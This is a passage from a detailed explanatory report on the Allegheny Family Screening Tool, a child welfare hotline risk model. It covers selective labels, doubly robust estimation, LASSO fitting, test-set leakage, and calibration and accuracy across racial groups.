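Deleted records may be a more serious problem. Before 2015, the county erased mandatory referrals from its own database when the state expunged them, and almost none from those years survive. Since January 2015, the county has kept them. V2's training rows end in July 2014, so their counts of past referrals leave out many mandatory referrals that would appear in a similar family's count in 2019. A family with three recorded referrals in 2019 may therefore have had fewer actual referrals than a family with three in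 2013, and the model would tend to score the later family too high. The effect is limited because mandatory referrals are a minority of the total.

### What V3 changed

The county replaced V2 after less than eight months. On July 23, 2019, it launched a version with new data elements, better handling of data delays and re-estimated weights, according to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince. That version is almost certainly V3, because a 2024 paper from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services labels scores from July 2019 onwards as V3.

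Much less is public about V3 than about its predecessors. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services page of AFST documents covers the tool only up to V2, so it does not show which data elements were new in V3 or whether the behavioural health fields returned. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) lists the family's child protection history, the courts, the jail and juvenile probation among the data sources for the version then in use. The county's current description of the tool mentions integrated data from the warehouse but gives no version number.

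### Using only child protection records

Much of this trouble comes from combining many agencies' data, and few places have a data warehouse like Allegheny County's. In 2016 the Children's Data Network at the University of Southern California received a two-year grant to find out whether a model for California could work with child protection records alone. Its trial model otherwise followed the Allegheny work closely.

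The researchers compared the 7% of children the model rated highest-risk with an equally large group that the state's Structured Decision Making form rated "very high risk". The figures come from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

| Later outcome | Model's top 7% | Form's top 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Foster care placement | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three additional referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
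| Substantiated allegation of abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The placement row is the least fair comparison, because the form's designers meant it to predict repeated maltreatment. But the model also did more than twice as well on the other two outcomes, which suggests that an agency's own history files contain much information that the form does not capture. The comparison does not measure what jail, birth or health records would have added, because neither method used a linked warehouse.

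A narrower model that uses only the agency's own records is easier to maintain, since changes to another agency's codes can't disrupt it, and it avoids the objections to using jail and benefits data. But it depends entirely on whom the agency has dealt with before, so it has very little information about a family reported for the first time. If the agency has watched some neighbourhoods more closely than others, there are no outside records to balance that.

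### Using caseworkers' notes

Most of what an agency knows about a family is in its caseworkers' written notes, which none of these models use. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena and Sage, 2022) compared caseworkers' notes with their scores on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 states adopted and that developers have since built into more complex algorithms. The scores often did not match what the caseworkers had written about a family's risk. A model trained on such scores would learn from a poor summary of what the caseworkers thought.

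Saxena and colleagues advise against training on the notes instead, even though the point above seems to support it. Their study of notes from the Midwestern agency used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. This method detected how risks rose and fell during a case, which a score taken at one moment leaves out. But the notes give the caseworker's side of events, and a model trained on them would learn the caseworker's biases too.

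In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tested how well case notes predict whether children will be reunified with their parents. They trained 14 models on records of 277 families who had left a Midwestern agency's family preservation programme. Some models used scores from two common assessment forms, some used 19 topics from the notes, and some used both. None of the models used race as an input.

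The best model using only assessment scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified 16.7% of the children who were not reunified, slightly worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. The best model using only the notes identified 35.7% of them. Moon and colleagues conclude that agencies should stop trying to predict outcomes from either source and use the notes to understand how cases unfold.

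That is a large conclusion to draw from so few families. The dataset for the best assessment-score model had only 145 families, most of them reunified, so the 16.7% must rest on a handful of children. The study also concerns a later stage of the system than a hotline, and its models had no counts of past referrals or placements, which make up much of the AFST. It is better evidence against those two assessment forms than against predictive models in general. Moon and colleagues themselves cite work by Field and others which found that adding text to structured data may reduce racial disparities in predictions of placement. At the hotline, however, a family that nobody has reported before has no casework notes to use.

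## Dealing with referrals that were never investigated

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the V2 training table has 82,211 rows, but the developers fitted the model to only the 45,801 (56%) in which staff had screened the child in. The live tool scores every new discretionary referral, including the kinds that staff used to close.

The other 36,410 rows also have labels, but these are hard to interpret. Roughly one screened-out child in twenty entered placement within two years, presumably after a later call led to an investigation. For the rest, a 0 can mean that the child was safe or that nobody investigated. A model trained on those zeros would partly learn which families staff tend to screen out.

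Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

Suppose X is a child's features, D is the screening decision (1 for screened in, 0 for screened out) and Y is the outcome. A model for all referrals should estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of the outcome for a child with features X, but a model fitted to investigated children estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1). De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model therefore predicts the outcome only for cases that a person had already picked out as worrying.

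### Selection, and the effect of investigating

Part of the trouble is selection, because staff decide which families to investigate partly based on what the caller says. V2 has the category of the allegation but not the call itself. Suppose two families have identical rows in the data, but one caller describes a bruise and the other an untidy kitchen. If staff investigate only the first family, the model learns how often families like the first have a child removed and applies that rate to the second.

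The county records its calls, but Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give three reasons for leaving the recordings out of the model: the case management software cannot analyse speech while the screener works, the model has to be interpretable, and the score should cover long-term risk rather than the immediate danger a call may convey.

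This kind of selection can even reverse the relationship between a sign and risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this happens in models that detect heart disease from electrocardiograms. If doctors order further tests on patients with normal-looking traces only when something else worries them, a normal trace can indicate higher risk among the tested patients.

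An investigation can also prevent a removal or lead to one. Even if staff chose which families to investigate by lottery, which would eliminate selection bias, the investigated cases would not show what happens to children whom the agency does not investigate.

### An accurate model that ranks families wrongly

In this made-up example, a model's only input is whether a family has a long history with the agency or none. Screeners also know whether the call was alarming or routine.

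| | Long history | No history |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarming calls | 100 of 100 investigated, 40 placed | 100 of 100 investigated, 40 placed |
| Routine calls | 500 of 900 investigated, 50 placed | 100 of 900 investigated, 2 placed |
| Placement rate among investigated children | 90 of 600 (15%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Placement rate if staff had investigated everyone | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |

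The last row assumes that the routine calls staff closed were like the routine calls they investigated.

The model, trained on the investigated children, predicts placement for 15% of children with a long history and 21% of those with none. If the developers test it on more investigated children from the same hotline, its predictions will exactly match the actual placement rates. But half of the investigated children with no history were the subject of alarming calls, compared with one in six of those with a long history.

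The 1,200 screened-out children all came from routine calls. If staff had investigated them, 10% of those with a long history would have entered placement, compared with 2% of those with no history. The model ranks these two groups in the wrong order, and the test cannot show this because it includes no screened-out children. A real model has many more features, some related to what callers say, so the distortion should usually be milder.

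### Predicting what follows a stated decision

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, argue that developers should state which decision a prediction assumes. Each child has two possible outcomes, Y⁰ if staff screen the referral out and Y¹ if they screen it in, but only one happens. A screener who wants to know how dangerous it is to close a referral needs P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), the risk if nobody investigates. A model trained on all past referrals instead estimates risk under the mix of decisions staff made, so it will rate a family as safe if similar families did well because the agency helped them.

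V2 also assumes a particular decision, but a different one, which is that staff investigate. Because it was trained on screened-in children, it in effect estimates P(Y¹ = 1 | X), the chance of placement if staff investigate. That estimate is useful for finding investigations likely to end in a removal, but it does not measure the danger to a child if staff don't investigate.

Placement is hard to use as the label for that danger because children are normally removed only after an investigation. Coston and her co-authors therefore predicted re-referral within six months, a weaker proxy for harm that let them study the decision screeners actually face.

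Estimating either risk from old records requires three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision staff made, and investigating one family does not change another family's outcome. Coston and colleagues consider this reasonable, though it may fail at an agency so short of investigators that one case delays the next.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among children with the same X, the decision is unrelated to what would have happened to them. Nobody can test this. Coston and her co-authors think it may hold because their data included the types of allegation and the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. A worrying detail that appears in none of those fields would break it.
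- **Overlap.** Every kind of child has some chance of receiving the decision in question. If staff never close referrals on newborns, for example, no records show what happens when they do.

If all three hold, P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) equals P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), and developers can train on the screened-out referrals. Testing is harder, because a model that does well on screened-out children may do badly on the ones staff chose to investigate.

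### The doubly robust estimate, step by step

To test a model on everyone, Coston and her co-authors use a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of the decision. The made-up hotline shows how it works. Suppose the old records say whether each call was alarming or routine, even though the live tool cannot use this. The aim is to find the placement rate if staff had investigated everyone. (For the risk under screening out, the steps are the same with the two decisions swapped.)

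1. Using the investigated children, fit a model that predicts each child's chance of placement, m, from family history and type of call.
2. Using all the children, fit a model that predicts each child's chance of being investigated, e.
3. Give each child the value m + (D / e) × (Y − m). For a screened-out child, D is 0 and the value is just the prediction m. For an investigated child, the formula adds the prediction's error, multiplied up because that child also stands in for similar children whom staff screened out.
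4. Average these values over all the children, or over a group such as those whom a risk model rates as high-risk.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 5% placement rate for routine calls about families with no history, when the true rate is 2%. Averaging its predictions over all 1,000 children with no history gives an estimated placement rate of 8.5%. But among the 100 routine cases that staff investigated, there were two placements, three fewer than the five the model predicted. Staff investigated one in nine such cases, so we multiply the difference by nine, which gives 27 fewer placements. Spread over 1,000 children, that lowers the estimate by 2.7 points to 5.8%, the true rate for the whole group.

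If the outcome model is right and the decision model is wrong, the errors add up to zero, and multiplying zero by the wrong number still gives zero. The estimate is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two models has to be right. This doesn't help if the type of call is missing from the records, because neither model can then account for it. The estimate also becomes unstable when e is close to zero, because one investigated child then represents hundreds of others.

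### Results on Allegheny County's records

Coston, Mishler and colleagues compared two models on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, with over 1,000 features for each call. They trained one model on all the calls and the other on only the screened-out calls. The model trained on all calls looked better when judged by recorded outcomes, but the two did about equally well on screened-out calls alone. The model trained on screened-out calls did better on the doubly robust estimates, which also showed that the model trained on all calls underestimated risk.

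The true risks in Allegheny County are unknown, so the researchers also ran a simulation in which they knew them. In the simulation, intervening cut the risk to a tenth. The wrong model again looked better when judged on recorded outcomes, while the doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth.

They also checked the two models against what the agency later did. If half of all calls were screened in, the model trained on screened-out calls would have flagged 73% of the cases that ended in placement, and the other model only about half. In random pairs of one placed child and one child who was investigated but not placed, the placed child had the higher score 62% of the time with the first model and 48% with the second, which is slightly worse than chance.

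This is good evidence against training on all referrals together when an investigation can change the outcome, but not against V2, which was trained only on screened-in children and predicts placement directly. The 62% figure is also not impressive, although both models had learned to predict re-referral rather than placement.

The choice of test also affects conclusions about race. The model trained on screened-out calls appeared to fit Black and white children unequally when judged by recorded outcomes. Staff had investigated Black children's cases more often, and the researchers argue that this lowered those children's recorded re-referrals. In the doubly robust test, the model's predictions matched the estimated risk in both groups. In the simulation, a standard fairness correction equalised error rates on recorded outcomes between two groups, but it raised a measure of missed risk from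 0.50 in both groups to 0.64 in the group that had received less help and 0.58 in the other.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova's study of runtime confounding is closer to V2's situation. Runtime confounding arises when old records contain something that influenced staff but that the live model cannot or may not use. In that case, training only on investigated children, as V2's developers did, gives biased predictions. The proposed remedy is to first calculate the doubly robust values using everything in the records, and then train the final model to predict those values from the permitted features alone. In the made-up example, the final model would predict 13% and 5.8% instead of 15% and 21%.

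The researchers tried this on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls, predicting whether the agency would offer a family services if staff screened the call in. The first stage used race and the allegations in the call, but the final model did not. The average squared error fell from 0.290 with ordinary training to 0.248. A simpler two-stage method, without the correction for errors, did almost as well, at 0.249.

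The predictions clearly improved but remained poor. For comparison, guessing 50% for every family gives an error of 0.250 on a yes-or-no outcome. In simulations where the hidden information mattered little, ordinary training sometimes did best. V2 may also have less to gain because it already includes the category of the allegation.

### Learning from screeners where they agree

Doubly robust methods still need overlap, meaning that every kind of referral must have some chance of being investigated. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova doubt that hotline data meet this condition. Experienced screeners close some kinds of referral almost every time, so the records contain few or no outcomes for them and a model can only extrapolate. The researchers suggest using the screeners' consistency as information about the missing outcomes. They train a model to predict the screener's decision, find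 the referrals that it gives less than a 5% chance of being screened in, and add them to the training data with the label 0.

Adding these labels made no difference to overall accuracy on the real Allegheny records. Staff were rarely so consistent about closing a referral, which left few labels to add. The ordinary placement model also gave fairly low scores to the referrals staff were most sure of closing, which is mildly reassuring about V2's extrapolation, at least for the clearest cases. When the researchers altered the data so that staff confidently closed many more referrals, the ordinary model did badly on those cases, and adding the labels corrected the problem.

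In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the idea to referrals that screeners almost always investigate. They also aim to capture danger that does not lead to placement, such as when a child needs help but not removal.

Only one screener handles each call, so nobody can directly measure agreement between screeners. The researchers again start with a model of screening decisions and pick out the referrals for which it is at least 95% sure of the decision. But one screener might have handled nearly all the calls of a certain type, such as those on night shifts. The researchers therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions were given slightly more weight. They keep a referral only if several screeners influence the prediction and mostly push it the same way, or if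 no screener has any noticeable influence. For these referrals, they use the screener's decision as the label instead of the recorded outcome. The others keep their original label.

The test used 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, the first for each child. For each model, the researchers took the investigated children it ranked highest and counted how many later entered placement, had a substantiated allegation or were offered services. The model trained on placement alone often missed children who had substantiated allegations or were offered services. A model trained only on screeners' decisions found more of these children but was much worse at predicting placement. The model trained on combined labels was considerably better than the placement model at predicting services and substantiation, and about as good at predicting placement.

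There are two reasons for caution. The researchers could count these outcomes only for investigated children, so the test does not show how the model ranks the uninvestigated families it was partly meant to help with. And investigators from the same agency decide on substantiation and services. If they share the screeners' ideas about which families need attention, a model that copies the screeners' decisions will appear to find more children in need.

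The main danger is that screeners may agree with each other and be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in simulations using emergency department records, with 20 simulated experts deciding which patients needed priority. When the experts were generally good, combined labels raised the chance of ranking a patient in need above one not in need from about 0.80 to 0.86. When half the experts turned away every woman, combined labels still helped slightly, because the other experts disagreed. When all 20 turned away every woman, the chance of a correct ranking fell to 0.60.

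We cannot tell from the records alone whether screeners agree because of knowledge or a shared prejudice. They may also agree because of a rule, such as the county's old requirement of a field screen for households with young children, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of what they believed. The researchers suggest checking whether the new labels sharply change the share of each group that the model selects. In the Allegheny test, 50.0% of the top-ranked calls involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the placement model. That makes a large new racial bias unlikely, but the check would not detect prejudices already present in both sets of labels.

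### Newer methods, and what agencies use

Several 2026 papers give a range of possible answers instead of assuming that the records contain everything staff knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* does this for cases where the decision-maker had information the algorithm lacked, and *Hidden Tails* does it for the worst outcomes.

The ranges can be wide if we assume nothing about the risk to screened-out children. In the made-up hotline, the placement rate if staff had investigated everyone could be anywhere from 9% to 49% for families with a long history, and from 4.2% to 84.2% for those with none. Assuming that screened-out children are at no greater risk than investigated ones with the same history narrows the ranges to 9% to 15% and 4.2% to 21%. These still overlap, so the data do not show which group is at greater risk. Observing more outcomes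 would narrow the ranges further, but staff would have to investigate some families they would otherwise leave alone.

*Better Together?* (2025) uses bounds to estimate how children would have fared if an algorithm alone had made the screening decisions. The best case assumes that the children it would have screened out would have been no worse off without an investigation. As the paper acknowledges, the algorithm beats human screeners "mechanically" under this assumption, so the result is not evidence that it would do so in practice.

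In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), clinicians judge how cardiac arrest patients would have recovered in cases where the real outcome cannot be known. A child protection agency could ask experienced investigators to review closed referrals in the same way, though they would have only the call and the records to go on. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) adapts doubly robust testing to populations with no recorded outcomes, which could suit an agency considering using another county's model.

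Developers who ask an AI system to write their modelling code can easily miss this problem. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a synthetic dataset based on the Allegheny hotline and asked for code to predict re-referral. Without further guidance, none of the 169 usable answers from the six older models estimated the risk if a referral is screened out. The five newer models did so in 34 of 150 answers. In another 86, they mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not account for it.

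Given just a plain description of how screening affects later outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the newer models gave the right answer almost every time. The right answer was mostly to train on screened-out cases, which works only under the assumptions above. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models to train that way, only 36% of the answers named any assumption.

No deployed hotline tool appears to use doubly robust training or labels based on screeners' agreement. De-Arteaga and her co-authors say their results are not a recommendation to deploy their method. Some agencies have taken the simpler approach of using a separate model for each decision. The re-referral model in V1 of the AFST, trained on screened-out children, estimated roughly the kind of risk that Coston and her co-authors recommend estimating, but over two years instead of their six months. When the county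 dropped it, the AFST lost its only model trained on children whom nobody had investigated.

Oregon's tool also made two predictions, the chance of removal if staff investigated a report and the chance of a new investigation if they closed it, according to Feathers's public records request, *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data*. The state introduced the tool with a small group of screeners in December 2018, according to the State of Oregon's *Safety Along the Life of a Case*. The state also says that staff assigned 51% of reports for investigation that year, so there were plenty of records for both decisions. Using separate models makes each score's assumptions clear, but it does not correct for what screeners heard on the phone.

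Selective labels can also worsen the retraining loop that critics fear. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which developers retrain a model only on the cases it had selected. Those cases never provide evidence against its predictions, so retraining pushes it to the most extreme prediction allowed. The AFST is less exposed to this problem because screeners can investigate low-scoring families and close referrals on high-scoring ones. But the more closely screeners follow the score, the fewer such cases there are to learn from.

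## Fitting the model and testing its accuracy

The AFST's developers fit V2 on about 70% of the 45,801 rows of data on investigated children and tested it on the other 30%.

### Logistic regression

V1 and V2 both use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

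z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the child's features, the β's are the weights (β₀ is a constant that applies to every child), and p is the predicted chance of placement. When z is 0, p is 50%. p approaches 100% as z increases and zero as z decreases.

Take the made-up siblings from the referral of July 1, 2013, and suppose the model has only two features:

z = −2.5 + 0.4 × (referrals in past year) + 1.1 × (placement episodes in past 548 days)

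The girl has two referrals and no earlier placement, so her z is −1.7 and her predicted chance is 15%. Her brother has three referrals and one earlier placement, so his z is −0.2 and his predicted chance is 45%.

In the example, though, the girl entered placement and her brother did not. The fitting procedure measures how wrong each prediction is with a loss, which is −log(p) for a child who entered placement and −log(1 − p) for one who did not. The girl's loss is 1.87 and her brother's is 0.60. A confident wrong prediction has a very large loss. The computer searches for the weights that give the lowest average loss over all the training rows.

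With hundreds of features, some of the patterns this search finds will be coincidences. Fitting a model to them is called overfitting. For example, one of V2's features counts alleged perpetrators aged over 65. If the training data included few such people, and several of the children in their referrals happened to enter placement, plain logistic regression would give the feature a large weight that would be useless for new referrals.

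### How LASSO drops features

V1's developers limited overfitting by choosing 71 features before they fitted the final model. For V2 they used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which selects features as part of the fitting. It looks for the weights that minimise

L(β) + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|)

where L is the average loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Every weight now has a cost proportional to its size, so a feature needs to improve the predictions enough to cover it.

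Suppose λ is 0.003, and giving some feature a weight would lower the average loss by at most 0.002 per unit of weight. Any weight would then add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the best weight is exactly zero and the feature drops out. A penalty on squared weights would leave weak features with tiny weights, because a weight of 0.01 would add only 0.0001 × λ to the penalty.

Overlapping features are especially likely to be dropped, because once one of them has a weight, the others add little. V2's final list includes counts of the child's referrals over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, but not the 180-day count that was in V1's data.

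The training loss cannot be used to choose λ, because it is always lowest with no penalty at all. The developers used ten-fold cross-validation instead:

1. Divide the training rows at random into ten parts.
2. For one value of λ, fit the model on nine parts and score the tenth.
3. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the tenth, and average the results.
4. Do the same for other values of λ, and keep the value with the best average.

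The chosen penalty was the one that gave the highest AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen child who entered placement has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. This penalty left 126 features with nonzero weights.

### Siblings on both sides of the split

The held-back rows are a fair test only if the model has learned nothing from them, and V1's test did not meet this condition. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) disclosed the mistakes. Several of the tool's developers co-wrote the paper.

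V1's developers had held back a random 30% of the rows for testing, so one child on a referral could be in the training data while a sibling from the same call was in the test data. Siblings share parents, a household and much of their history, and usually either all enter placement or all stay at home. A chance pattern the model learned from one sibling would then improve its prediction for the other, but not for a child from a new family.

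The developers had also chosen the 71 features using all the rows, before they separated out the test set. Some features may have been chosen because they happened to match outcomes in the test rows.

When Chouldechova and her co-authors repeated the V1 procedure without these faults, the AUC was 0.74, compared with the county's published figures of between 0.769 and 0.783. The leak had made the test results look better without changing the deployed model. The researchers maintain that finding it earlier would not have affected the decision to deploy, but the county made that decision with an inflated estimate of the model's accuracy.

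The two accounts of the mistake differ on whether any individual child appeared in both sets. The 2018 paper reports that some did, on different referrals, while the V2 report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that only siblings were split between the sets. Both treat the split siblings as the main problem.

For V2, the developers kept all the children on a referral in the same set, which left 32,224 rows for training and 13,577 for testing. They checked that the two sets had a similar average number of children per referral. The V2 report describes the ten cross-validation parts only as random, so children on the same referral may have been in different parts. That could have made the chosen penalty slightly too weak, but it would not have inflated the final test results.

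A random split also can't measure how accurate the model will be in later years, because the test rows come from the same years as the training rows. At the end of 2014, five months after the last referral in the data, Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and the number of referrals rose. Chouldechova and colleagues expected this to make the placement model less accurate, but a test on referrals from 2010 to 2014 could not measure by how much.

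### Four methods compared

The developers compared LASSO with plain logistic regression and two methods built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The random forest averaged the results of 500 separate trees. XGBoost added 1,000 trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
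| Plain logistic regression | 0.640 | 0.627–0.654 |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 0.748–0.772 |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 0.752–0.775 |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 0.747–0.770 |

Three of the methods did equally well. Plain logistic regression was much worse, probably because of overfitting, though the gap is surprisingly large for a training set of 32,000 rows. The gap overstates V2's improvement over V1, because V1 did not use every available feature. The corrected figure for V1 is 0.74, so the gain was about two points, though the two versions were tested differently.

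The county chose LASSO mostly for practical reasons. A LASSO model is a list of weights, which staff can install, check and repair fairly easily. A fault in a thousand linked trees is much harder to trace, which matters because the AFST depends on many databases whose contents change. LASSO also gave the most similar results for Black and other children on one of the measures the county used. *Better Together?* reports that the developers of the Colorado model considered the same two tree methods and chose LASSO because it ran faster.

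V2's figures seem to support this choice, but the tree methods had looked better a year earlier. In the 2018 paper, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.80 on the same county's referrals, 0.06 higher than the corrected V1. The available features changed in between, and the V2 report does not explain why the advantage disappeared.

### What the flag gets right and wrong

An AUC describes how well a model ranks children, but a hotline needs to know what happens when it acts on a score. The V2 report therefore tests a "high-risk" flag, which applies when the highest score on a referral is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. In the test data, LASSO flagged 23.8% of referrals. A child entered placement within two years in 47.6% of the flagged referrals, and these made up 53.7% of all the referrals with a placement. In every 1,000 investigated referrals, that comes to:

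| | Placement within two years | No placement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

These counts use the percentages in the report's table, but its text gives 25%, 43% and 55%. The table is more believable because its percentages for all four methods imply the same total of about 211 placements per 1,000 referrals, as they should with the same test data. The figures in the text imply about 195.

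The 47.6% is the flag's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases in which the outcome then occurs. It is more than twice the placement rate for all investigated referrals (21.1%), so the flag is informative. But slightly more than half of the flagged referrals did not end in placement, and the flag missed nearly half of the placements that occurred. About one in eight unflagged referrals ended in placement. Even among referrals with the highest possible score, 20, only about 55% ended in placement.

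A random forest would have flagged 13 more referrals per 1,000 than the simpler model. It would also have found about six more of the placements, mostly because it would have flagged more families.

Placement is only a proxy for maltreatment, so the model was not necessarily wrong about the 125 flagged referrals that did not lead to placement or the 98 unflagged ones that did. The counts also may not hold for referrals that staff closed without investigating, because the test included only investigated ones.

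Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a thought experiment, the "oracle test", to separate objections about accuracy from other objections. In it, a model predicts every placement perfectly, so it flags the 211 referrals and no others. People could still object that placement is a poor stand-in for maltreatment, and improving the AUC would not address that. Nor would it address the objections that the model does not show why a family is at risk or that nobody knows whether an investigation would help.

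### Accuracy for Black children and other children

V2's AUC was 0.744 for Black children (95% interval 0.728–0.760) and 0.774 for all other children (0.756–0.791). The intervals overlap slightly, but a rough calculation from their widths suggests that chance would seldom produce a gap this large. The model is probably a little less accurate at ranking Black children by their risk of placement than at ranking other children.

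These figures compare Black children only with other Black children, and non-Black children only with one another. They do not show whether a score of 18 means the same thing in both groups. That is a question of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Chouldechova and colleagues call a model well calibrated by race if, for every score s and every racial group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = P(Y = 1 | S = s)

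where Y = 1 means that the child entered placement. Once the score is known, race should tell us nothing more about the chance of placement.

Their corrected copy of V1 failed this test at the top of the scale. Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of white children entered placement. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to enter placement as a Black child with a score of 18. Calibration was also poor for scores of 1 to 5. A random forest was better calibrated for low scores but had the same problem at the top.

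The model overstated white children's risk relative to Black children's, the opposite of what many critics would expect. But the test uses placement as its measure of actual risk. If officials removed Black children who were in less danger than the white children they removed, placement rates would differ in the same way, and adjusting the scores to match those rates would build that difference into the tool.

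For V2, the county relied on relative risk, meaning the placement rate among flagged children divided by the rate among unflagged children. It was 3.10 for Black children and 3.20 for others, the closest match of the four methods. With XGBoost, the figures were 2.54 and 3.33. The V2 report takes the close match as a sign that the model is not miscalibrated, but two groups can have the same relative risk even if flagged children in one are much more likely to be placed. If 60% of flagged and 20% of unflagged children entered placement in one group, and 30% and 10% did in another, the relative risk would be 3 in both, but flagged children in the first group would be twice as likely to be placed as those in the second. The report also acknowledges that non-Black children still seemed to get scores that were slightly too high relative to Black children's.

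Good calibration would not make error rates equal across groups either. Suppose that in two groups, flagged children have a 50% chance of placement and unflagged children have a 10% chance. If 30% of children in group A and 20% in group B enter placement, the flag must apply to half of group A and a quarter of group B. Among children who never enter placement, it then applies to 36% in group A and 16% in group B. It also misses 17% of the placements in group A and 38% in group B. When placement rates differ, a useful but imperfect flag cannot have both equal calibration and equal error rates across groups. In the copy of V1, mixed-race children had a significantly higher false positive rate when the developers flagged the top 25% of scores, so their families were the most exposed to unnecessary flags.

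### Checking scores against hospital records

All the tests so far use placement, which the agency helps to bring about. To test whether the scores also track harm that the agency does not record, the developers used records from the children's hospital in Pittsburgh, which the county had matched to referred children. They compared high-risk referrals with all others, using V2 scores. The results are odds ratios, which for rare events are close to the ratio of the two groups' rates.

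| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Cancer served as a placebo test because maltreatment does not cause it, so a good risk score should not predict it. If the score did predict cancer, it might be reflecting something else, such as which families use this hospital most or whose records are easiest to match. The V2 report finds no strong link between the score and cancer, and concludes that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only".

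The report's table contradicts this for non-Black children. Their odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than their odds ratio for abusive injury. This may be due to chance, because childhood cancer is rare and the analysis had a separate row for each referral, so one child with cancer could count several times. But the placebo test failed for this group, and some of the apparent link with injuries may have the same unknown cause as the link with cancer.

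A later paper on the hospital records had clearer results. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (*JAMA Pediatrics*, August 2020), Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues studied 47,305 children and compared the 5% at highest risk with the half at lowest risk.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Highest 5% | Lowest 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
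| Abusive injury | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The paper found no association with cancer. Its ratios are much larger than the odds ratios in the V2 report, partly because it compares children at the two ends of the scale and leaves out the 45% in between.

The study is good evidence against the most extreme criticism, that the score reflects only the agency's own habits. But it does not settle the debate about using removal as a proxy for harm, although Vaithianathan says it does in *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020), an announcement from her university, AUT. Most discretionary referrals concern neglect, which seldom appears in hospital records as an injury. Poverty may raise the chance of both an injury and a removal. Doctors also decide which injuries to record as abuse, and what they know about a family could influence them. The absolute numbers are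 small too, since only 2 of every 1,000 children in the highest group had a recorded visit for an abusive injury.

The racial difference is harder to interpret. Vaithianathan interprets it to mean that the tool is especially sensitive to the risks white children face, and that the system may be underprotecting them. The same figures also mean that a high score is a weaker indicator of injury risk for Black children than for white children. Yet in the calibration test on V1, high-scoring Black children were more likely than high-scoring white children to enter placement. One explanation for both results is that the agency and the courts removed Black children for reasons less closely tied to physical danger. Odds ratios cannot confirm this, because they do not show how often each group was injured at a given score.

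#### Deaths and near-deaths

The developers also checked whether higher scores were associated with death or near-death from maltreatment more than 50 days after the referral. The chance rose by an average of 0.074 per 1,000 (95% interval 0.040–0.108) with each extra point on V2's 20-point scale. A score of 20 therefore corresponds to roughly seven more cases in 10,000 than a score of 10.

The association between the score and the worst outcomes is statistically clear and in the expected direction, and its absence would have been alarming. But this does not mean that the tool can identify the children who will die, because nearly every child with a high score will not die. The test also did not help in choosing a method. The estimates for the other three methods ranged from 0.059 to 0.070, too close to LASSO's to tell apart, even though one of them, plain logistic regression, was far worse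 at predicting placement.

### Comparison with a manual form

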